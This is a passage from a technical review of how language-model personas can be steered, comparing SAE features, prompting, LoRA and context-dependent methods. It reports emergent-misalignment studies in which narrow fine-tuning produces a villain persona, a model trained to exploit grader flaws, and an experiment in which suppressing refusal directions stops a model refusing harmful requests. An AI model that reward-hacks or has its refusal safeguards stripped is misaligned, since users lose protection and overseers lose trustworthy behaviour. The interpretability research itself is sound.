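*Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench published by Jørgensen and Hansen in May 2026, puts much of the blame on the labels. AxBench took its concepts from feature labels written by language models. Wu and colleagues themselves say that such labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. One label in their full list is "terms related to programming errors and error handling", which would be hard to fit naturally into a travel guide.

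Jørgensen and Hansen used the tags that people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A post about baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb". They checked whether each SAE feature's activity on a post predicted the post's tags, and kept only the best matches. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with each feature at 20 strengths, and used cross-validation to choose the strength from different answers than the ones they reported.

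With tags from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as high as the LoRA result from AxBench. It still scored lower than prompting. Three details make the comparison with LoRA less favourable than it sounds:

- The concepts were easier. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands simple labels better.
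- They reran prompting on the new concepts but took the LoRA score from AxBench, where it came from harder concepts and different layers. LoRA would probably have improved too.
- They started from features that matched a tag well. As with the output score, concepts without a good feature dropped out.

Tuning the strength for each feature probably doesn't explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but in the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept. The two teams did apply the features differently. Jørgensen and Hansen set each feature's strength to a fixed value. Wu and colleagues had found that this method, with an average score of 0.088, worked worse than adding the feature's direction.

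On the concept score alone, SAE steering nearly matched prompting, so most of its remaining disadvantage is in fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage", which their examples illustrate. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model with an amplified alcohol feature correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about the dangers of excessive drinking. That answer scored 1.5 out of 2. Asked about Walt Disney, the model with an amplified ornithology feature wrote that he started life as a mousy-looking bird and grew up alongside finches and sparrows. The judge gave that answer 0 for including the concept, which looks like a mistake.

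Jørgensen and Hansen also tried the method on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, but could not steer it well with a public set of SAEs for that model.

### From a topic to a whole persona

None of these experiments tests anything close to a persona. AxBench adds one concept to a single answer of up to 128 tokens, and a single habit, such as mentioning alcohol in every reply, does not make a persona. The scoring could even penalise a model for staying in character. If a model playing a sulky teenager refused to answer the question, it would get 0 for following the instruction and therefore 0 overall.

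A short prompt can also give the schoolteacher all her traits at once and explain when each one applies, whereas a researcher using features has to select and balance them. A benchmark of single concepts doesn't measure this advantage. Even the near tie with fine-tuning that Feng and colleagues reported concerned single traits.

A fair test would use the same description of the schoolteacher for prompting, fine-tuning and steering, and hold long conversations with each version in classroom and staffroom settings. Judges would score each trait and her knowledge of chemistry separately, and check whether the persona had changed after fifty turns. The test should also include users who try to talk her out of the role, since a prompt is only more text in the conversation, while a steering vector or a fine-tune keeps acting on every token.

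Character training, which companies use to shape the personality of their assistants, works at the level of whole personas. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They fine-tuned three open-weight models to have 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles, and adds synthetic data in which the model reflects on its own character. They measured the preferences revealed by the models' choices and found broad changes in character.

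Fine-tuning through character training reportedly shaped the assistant more effectively, and with more control, than system prompts or activation steering did. On AxBench, prompting beat fine-tuning, but the tasks were very different. A prompt can easily get a model to mention a bridge, and 72 examples are not much to fine-tune on. Character training uses data made for the purpose and aims to change the model's values as well as its choice of words. Steering came out behind in both cases, but activation steering includes dense vectors as well as SAE features, so the character training result isn't direct evidence about sparse combinations.

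### How little has to change

Fine-tuning can also reveal something about the complexity of a persona if researchers restrict how much it may change. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a learned update to it:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ scales the update. The rank is $r$. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a full update has 25 million numbers, while a rank-1 update has 10,000.

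Training a single rank-1 adapter, the update to one matrix, is enough to give a model a villainous persona. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even with a single rank-1 adapter, and credits this result to 2025 papers by Turner et al. and Soligo et al. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice with one rank-1 adapter. The model soon gave misaligned answers to harmless questions on other subjects.

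Their other results were less clear. When they switched to good financial advice, about 40 examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further bad advice no longer brought it back. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is real but more brittle than earlier work implied.

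Rao and colleagues also looked for the moment at which the villain persona appears. Turner and co-authors had reported that the adapter's direction rotates suddenly around the time misalignment begins, which would suggest that training activates an existing persona. Rao and colleagues saw a spike in rotation at step 200, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour. Isayama and co-authors saw the same rotation when they trained on harmless data, a result cited in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026). The rotation is therefore not a reliable sign of a persona.

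In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code at several ranks. Larger updates produced a less complete villain.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% | 5.4% |

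Full fine-tuning on the same data produced only 0.3% misaligned answers. Small differences between the rows may not mean much, since rank 32 gave 3.4% in the main comparison, but the overall trend is clear. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a villain persona the model already represents, which takes less capacity and also makes insecure code more likely. On their account, an update with more capacity learns insecure coding separately, without strengthening the persona.

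If that is right, the rank at which a persona appears depends on what else the model could learn from the data and does not measure the persona's complexity. The pattern also has exceptions. In the 7B and 14B models, misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, and bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers even with full fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that such rates can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

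Rank-1 updates can teach reasoning as well as villainous personas. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used them to train Qwen2.5 32B to reason step by step in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, with only 1,000 examples from a reasoning model. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning. Across three benchmarks, the rank-1 version achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Most of that ability must already have been in the model, because 1,000 examples could hardly teach it mathematics from scratch.

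A prompt can specify a persona with little information. "You are a tired schoolteacher" is about six tokens. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so six of them take at most 108 bits to specify, slightly less than the 118 bits needed to name ten features out of 16,384. The small size of a prompt or fine-tune limits how much new information the model needed to play a character, but not how many features are involved while the character is speaking.

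### Why a rank-1 change is not one SAE feature

A rank-1 adapter and an SAE feature look very similar on paper. For an input $x$, their contributions are

$$\Delta W x = \alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_i(x)\,d_i$$

In both cases, one direction determines how much to add and another determines what to add. Masiak and colleagues describe each component of their own adapters as a conditional steering vector, which adds its direction only when the input triggers it. Even if a rank-1 adapter can create a villain, the villain need not be a single feature, for several reasons.

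First, the adapter's effect depends on the input and can change sign. Suppose $b$ is a direction for warmth, and $a \cdot x$ is +1 when the schoolteacher talks to a pupil and −1 when she talks to a colleague. One rank-1 change then makes her warmer with pupils and colder with colleagues. Steering with a warmth feature at a fixed strength can't do this. A difference-in-means vector might miss the change entirely, because the average effect is zero if she spends half her time with pupils and half with colleagues.

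Second, $b$ doesn't have to match any feature in a dictionary. Fine-tuning learns whatever direction makes the training answers more likely. That direction could be a dense mixture of thousands of SAE features, and the adapter would still have rank 1, because rank is the number of dimensions in the weight change and is unrelated to sparsity. Similarly, a set of personas can be low-dimensional without being sparse.

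Masiak and colleagues also point out that a single direction has to do all the work of the fine-tune, so it will tend to mix several functions. Adding more directions creates a different problem. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

so the same update can be split into components in infinitely many ways. In an ordinary adapter of rank 32, the individual directions have no fixed meaning, and counting them doesn't reveal how many concepts the model has learned.

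A "rank-1" fine-tune can also consist of many separate changes. Ward and colleagues put a rank-1 adapter on seven matrices in each of the model's 64 layers, for a total of 448 adapters, each with its own pair of directions. A language model examined what activated the adapters and judged only 22% to have one clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary neurons. They then trained an SAE on the adapters' activations. It found roughly 2,000 features, with 16 active at a time, and 62% had one clear meaning. So even this very small fine-tune was a mixture that an SAE could break down further.

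Steering with individual adapter directions gave inconclusive results. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal strength, and at that point the model mostly kept interrupting itself with "Wait". The adapters together clearly changed the model's behaviour, but that doesn't mean any single direction could do so alone.

Drake and Eberstadt found a similar gap between the effects of fine-tuning and of a single direction. They calculated a direction for the misaligned persona and compared it with the change in activations that fine-tuning caused. Even at rank 1, where misalignment was most common, the cosine similarity was only 0.17, which is well above chance but means that less than 3% of the squared length of the change lay along the persona direction. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so about half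 of them did not depend on it. Adding the direction to a different Qwen model made 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

Masiak and colleagues' adapters could offer a more direct way to count the directions a persona needs. Each adapter has many components but uses only the $k$ most active ones for each token, so its whole effect on a token is a sum of at most $k$ learned steering vectors. Researchers could train such adapters on the tired schoolteacher with smaller and smaller values of $k$ and see when she stops being convincing in the classroom or the staffroom. This would count directions created by training, so researchers would still have to check whether those directions match features the model already had.

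## Tests for multi-dimensional and nonlinear structure

Most of the steering described so far adds the same few directions at every token. This could fail to produce a persona for three reasons. A trait may lie along a curve or surface instead of a straight line. A persona may need a subspace with dozens of dimensions. Or the right vector to add may depend on the situation, such as whom the schoolteacher is talking to. Researchers have looked for all three, mostly in concepts much simpler than a persona.

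### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or never appear together. Latitude and longitude, for example, could be two separate features if they vary independently, and so could two dog breeds if they never appear together.

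"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped SAE features with similar directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group placed the seven days of the week around a circle in the right order. Other groups did the same for months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

To test whether models use these circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the models towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did.

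A circle can defeat a fixed steering vector. Put day $k$ at the point

$$p_k = \big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big)$$

The step from each day to the next, $p_{k+1} - p_k$, is about 0.87 long but points in a different direction for each day. The seven steps return to the starting point, so their average is exactly zero. A difference-in-means vector for "one day later" would therefore be zero, even though the change is a simple rotation. The same cancellation occurs for the schoolteacher who is warm to pupils and cold to colleagues.

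A circle is still compatible with sparse combinations because it lies in a plane, so two directions with positive or negative weights can reach every point on it. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Seven separate states

The circle suggests that a model could represent Monday evening as a point between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little evidence for this. They steered Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday circle in equal steps, starting at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. Steering at layers closer to the output gave smoother changes, which may explain why earlier work reported a continuous ring.

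They also tested whether the model might store anything between the days on the circle. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt left unclear which of two days was meant, activations mostly moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it.

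A dictionary with one feature per weekday would describe these states well, so states arranged along a curve can still have a sparse description. The weekday result also suggests that steering halfway from a schoolteacher to a pirate might not produce a blend of the two. The model could remain a schoolteacher until the steering passes a threshold, then switch. This may not apply to traits such as warmth and sarcasm, which vary by degree, whereas days fall into seven distinct categories. Gupta and colleagues say that continuous concepts such as colour still need the same tests.

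### Whether SAEs capture curved concepts

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied several concepts of this kind, including colour, temperature and age. A manifold here is a low-dimensional curve or surface inside the much higher-dimensional activation space. In Llama 3.1 8B, colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl.

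An SAE has several ways to represent a surface that occupies three dimensions. It could use the same three features for every point and vary their strengths (capture). It could use a different feature for each small patch (shattering). Or it could use many overlapping features, each active over part of the surface (dilution).

They first trained SAEs on artificial data containing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. With many more, they spread each shape over redundant features. They then tested five types of SAE on Llama, with 64 to 256 features active per token. On average, reconstructing a concept well took far more features than the concept had dimensions, so these SAEs were in the dilution regime. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some features that were active for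 one year in every ten and others that indicated the decade.

If warmth lies on a curve, a mildly warm character and a very warm one could have different sets of features. An average over both would need both sets, so counting its features would exaggerate how complicated warmth is. Strengthening a single feature could also push the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as one reason that steering with individual features is often ineffective or brittle.

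One proposed method looks for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, after accounting for how often each is active. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Political bias is the closest of these to a persona trait. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as the search for circles did, worked poorly, so that search may have missed structures of this kind.

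The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues, by contrast, builds every activation from one-dimensional features. It also requires every small set of atoms to be linearly independent. Seven weekday atoms lying exactly in one plane would violate this requirement, since any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. Real weekday activations have other dimensions as well, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it suggests testing whether a large SAE with a suitable L0 represents a curved trait with a few stable features or still spreads it over many.

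### Personas as subspaces

A persona might also need many directions even if none of its traits is curved. Malik and ElSherief tested this in October 2026 in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B 350 mathematics problems, with and without an instruction such as "You are a frustrated assistant", and averaged the activations over each prompt. They then repeated two steps:

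1. Train a linear classifier to tell whether the prompt contained the persona instruction. The classifier's weights give a direction $w$.
2. Remove that direction from every activation by multiplying it by

$$P = I - \frac{w w^{\top}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

They stopped removing directions when the classifier's accuracy was about to fall to chance. The removed directions form the persona subspace, and the rest form the content subspace.

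At layer 20, the six personas each needed 18 to 23 directions in Llama and 26 to 36 in Qwen. Four of the personas were simple rules: use emoji, write in capitals, answer in Chinese and refuse to answer. The other two were a frustrated assistant and an Indian assistant. A more complex persona, such as a tired schoolteacher, could well need more directions.

These counts probably overstate how many directions matter for behaviour. In Llama, the persona subspace contained at least 93% of the squared length of each ordinary difference-in-means vector, so it mostly adds further directions to the usual one. For emoji, the first direction alone gave an average of 9.5 emoji per answer, about 70% of the 13.5 given by the whole subspace.

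Refusal depended more on the later directions. Malik and ElSherief suppressed the 22 refusal directions cumulatively, starting with the first, and recorded when the model stopped refusing each harmful request. Suppressing the first few was often enough for requests about fraud or hacking, but the model tended to keep refusing requests involving physical harm or harassment until more were suppressed. A single refusal direction may therefore work well on one subject and poorly on another.

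They also tested what remained in Llama's content subspace. Linear classifiers could no longer detect the personas, with accuracies of 49% to 55% where chance is 50%, but nonlinear classifiers reached 63% to 79%. Some information about the persona therefore remained in a form that cannot be read from any single direction.

This is the most direct evidence here of nonlinear persona structure, but it comes from reading activations, and the model may not use the information. The nonlinear classifiers could also have detected traces of the instruction's wording. When the researchers extracted directions with a nonlinear classifier instead, control over the personas was similar overall, except that strengthening the Chinese persona worked about 50% better.

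Nor do 22 directions mean 22 SAE features, since each direction could be a dense mixture, like a principal component of persona space.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) tests whether traits add up by extracting a direction for a combination of traits directly, then measuring how much of it the single-trait directions explain. For the schoolteacher, this would mean comparing a vector made from answers that are both tired and patient with the sum of a tiredness vector and a patience vector. A large unexplained remainder would show that the combination has a direction of its own.

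### When the right push depends on context

A fixed vector can work well if the ideal push is similar in most contexts. Let $v(c)$ be the ideal push in context $c$. The fixed vector closest to all of them is their average, $\bar{v}$, and it accounts for this share of their squared length:

$$\frac{\lVert \bar{v} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert v(c) \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the schoolteacher always needs a push of length 3 towards tiredness, plus a push of length 2 towards warmth in the classroom and away from warmth in the staffroom. If the two directions are perpendicular and each setting is equally common, the warmth pushes average to zero and the share is 9/13, or 69%. The fixed vector misses the other 31%, the part that makes her treat pupils and colleagues differently.

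Two features are still enough to describe her in this example if their weights can change with context. So context dependence is evidence against fixed weights, but not necessarily against sparsity.

Researchers could measure this share for real personas. Gupta and colleagues did something similar for weekdays. They took thousands of web excerpts that ended in a day and swapped in each of the other six. The context moved all seven days by nearly the same amount, and their arrangement hardly changed. By the formula above, the fixed differences between days account for roughly 95% of the squared length within the plane of the circle. To repeat the experiment with characters, researchers would run each conversation as a schoolteacher, a pirate and the Assistant, then check whether the differences between the characters stay the same across conversations.

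One simple way to adapt a push to its context is to scale whatever the activation already contains. Malik and ElSherief split an activation into its content and persona parts and multiplied only the latter by $\beta$:

$$x' = x_{\text{content}} + \beta\, x_{\text{persona}}$$

With $\beta = 2$, the push is larger when the persona is stronger. This was compared with adding or subtracting a fixed difference-in-means vector in Llama, using 150 mathematics problems.

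| Persona | Scaling: suppress | Scaling: strengthen | Fixed vector: suppress | Fixed vector: strengthen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | −54% | +71% | −17% | +30% |
| Capital letters | −15% | +15% | −22% | +15% |
| Indian assistant | −79% | +93% | 0% | −3% |
| Chinese | −44% | +7% | −51% | +1% |
| Frustrated | −12% | +6% | −6% | +6% |
| Refusal | −4% | +1% | −22% | +1% |

The numbers are changes in the score for how strongly the persona appears. Scaling worked much better for the emoji and Indian personas, but the fixed vector was better at suppressing refusal and slightly better at suppressing capitals and Chinese. The methods differ in the number of directions as well as the type of intervention, since scaling used about 20 directions and the fixed vector used one. Scaling along a single direction would show which difference mattered.

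Scaling can't create a persona that is absent, because multiplying zero by $\beta$ still gives zero. Every prompt in these tests already contained the persona instruction, so the results concern making a persona stronger or weaker, whereas sparse control requires producing it without instructions.

Other methods learn the change from data. *MetaSteer* (2026) trains a nonlinear intervention that depends on the context, on the grounds that one vector cannot suit every context if a concept's representation varies with the input. *Persona Dosing* (2026) computes the change from a description of a trait and a requested average score. It uses one velocity field for all the traits, which is a function that gives a direction of movement for each point in a space. It also cites work by Luo and co-authors, who add a persona vector and then apply a separate denoising step to get a better balance between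 trait expression and fluency. Some of the harm from adding a fixed vector therefore seems to be repairable afterward.

Context dependence could matter even more for combinations of traits. According to *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), adding several trait vectors often causes interference, because one vector moves the activation to a place where the next no longer works as intended. The paper proposes Sequential Adaptive Steering to handle these interactions. Feng and colleagues also adapt their trait weights to the conversation, but they compared their method with an unsteered model, so their high win rates don't show how much adapting the weights helped.

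There are also theories of why a fixed vector might fail. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), each input has its own axis for a concept, and a good steering vector must point partly along that axis and partly away from it. If $\theta$ is the angle between the vector and the axis, the model assumes that the effect is proportional to

$$(\cos\theta)^m (\sin\theta)^n$$

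where $m$ and $n$ depend on the concept. The effect is largest when $\tan^2\theta = n/m$, which is 45° if the two exponents are equal. Since each input has a different axis, one vector can't be at the best angle for all of them. But the formula assumes that the two contributions multiply, and another rule would give a different best angle.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a check to run before steering. It compares how well a concept can be read through the model's own output layer and with a nonlinear probe. If both do badly, the concept isn't present at that layer yet, and no steering method will work there. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, a difference-in-means vector fails because it doesn't line up with the output. The evidence comes from 24 sets of short prompts that each have one correct answer. A persona affects many words and has no single correct answer,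 so the check would need adapting.

### Describing activations in sentences

A weighted sum of features doesn't show how those features relate to each other. If we add up features for "warm", "cold", "pupils" and "colleagues", we can't tell whether the schoolteacher is warm to pupils and cold to colleagues or the other way round. A dictionary could have separate features for "warm to pupils" and "cold to colleagues", but it would need one for every such pairing, whereas a sentence can express any of them with a small vocabulary.

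Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) use sentences in place of sums. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. They first trained both on summaries written by Claude. They then used reinforcement learning to make the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to the original $x$, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

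$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation $\bar{x}$. Scores rose from about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so the text doesn't seem to work mainly as a secret code.

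The NLA's descriptions aren't necessarily shorter than a list of features. With a vocabulary the size of Gemma's, 500 tokens could contain up to about 9,000 bits, though ordinary English contains far less. Naming 64 active features out of 2.1 million takes about 1,050 bits, and recording their strengths takes more. The NLA's decoder is also a large language model, so much of the information needed to rebuild the activation is in the decoder rather than in the text.

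Editing a description can change the model's behaviour. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They converted both versions into activations and steered with the difference. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model more likely to give an odd number when the user asked for one. Although the descriptions were compositional, the final step in both tests was ordinary steering, which added a dense vector at a single token.

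The most relevant result for personas comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic trained to exploit known flaws in the models that grade its answers. This motive led to many odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An SAE had features for individual habits but none for the motive, whereas NLA descriptions often mentioned the motive. A list of features might likewise miss whatever connects a persona's habits. The comparison was uneven, though, because the NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation and so started with its knowledge, while the SAE was trained only on general data.

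A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can achieve a good reconstruction even when its description is false. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than claims about details. A replication on Qwen 2.5 7B, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained one NLA on normal summaries and another on deliberately false ones. The NLA trained on false summaries explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the other, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text reached 67%.

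If the end of a sentence accounts for most of the score, an NLA could score well without reliably describing the speaker. These experiments also didn't test whether an edited description can turn the Assistant into another character. Researchers could test this by replacing "helpful assistant" with "tired schoolteacher who is patient with pupils" and applying the resulting change throughout a conversation.

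### A fair test

A direct test would mainly compare steering with a fixed sparse vector, a fixed dense vector and a change that depends on the context. It would train each on the same model, layer and conversations, and test them with no persona instruction in the prompt. A fourth version, with a few features whose weights can vary, would show whether any advantage comes from using more directions or from adapting to the context.

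| | Same push at every token | Push depends on the activation $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| A few SAE features | $\sum_i w_i d_i$ | $\sum_i w_i(x)\, d_i$ |
| Any direction | $v$ | $g(x)$ |

Researchers should train all four on the same examples with the same objective. On AxBench, a trained vector scored more than twice as high as a difference in means, so comparing tuned features with an untuned dense vector would favour the features. Researchers should also repeat the sparse versions with, say, 1, 5, 20 and 100 features to see how performance changes.

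Researchers have to compare the two methods at equal coherence. Suppose the sparse vector gets a persona score of 60 with 5% of answers incoherent, and the context-dependent method gets 75 with 20% incoherent. We can't tell which is better, because the sparse vector might also reach 75 if applied more strongly. Researchers could run each method at many strengths, plot persona score against incoherence, and compare the scores where 10% of answers are incoherent. They should count repetitive answers as incoherent, since simple detectors often miss them.

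A context-dependent method can have far more parameters than a fixed vector. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a fixed vector has 4,096 parameters, while a full linear map from activations to the vectors added to them has about 16.8 million. Such a map could memorise the training conversations without learning the character. The researchers could train on classroom and staffroom scenes and test on a meeting with parents, where the schoolteacher has to be patient and frank with the same person. They should score each setting separately, because a fixed vector could get a good average by making her moderately warm to everyone.

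*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) could supply much of the material. It compares prompting, fixed steering vectors and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours, including persona archetypes and public figures, with 1,000 test prompts each. Its prompting baseline uses GPT-4, whose activations outside researchers can't access. A new version would therefore need to run every method on one open model and add the sparse and context-dependent methods.
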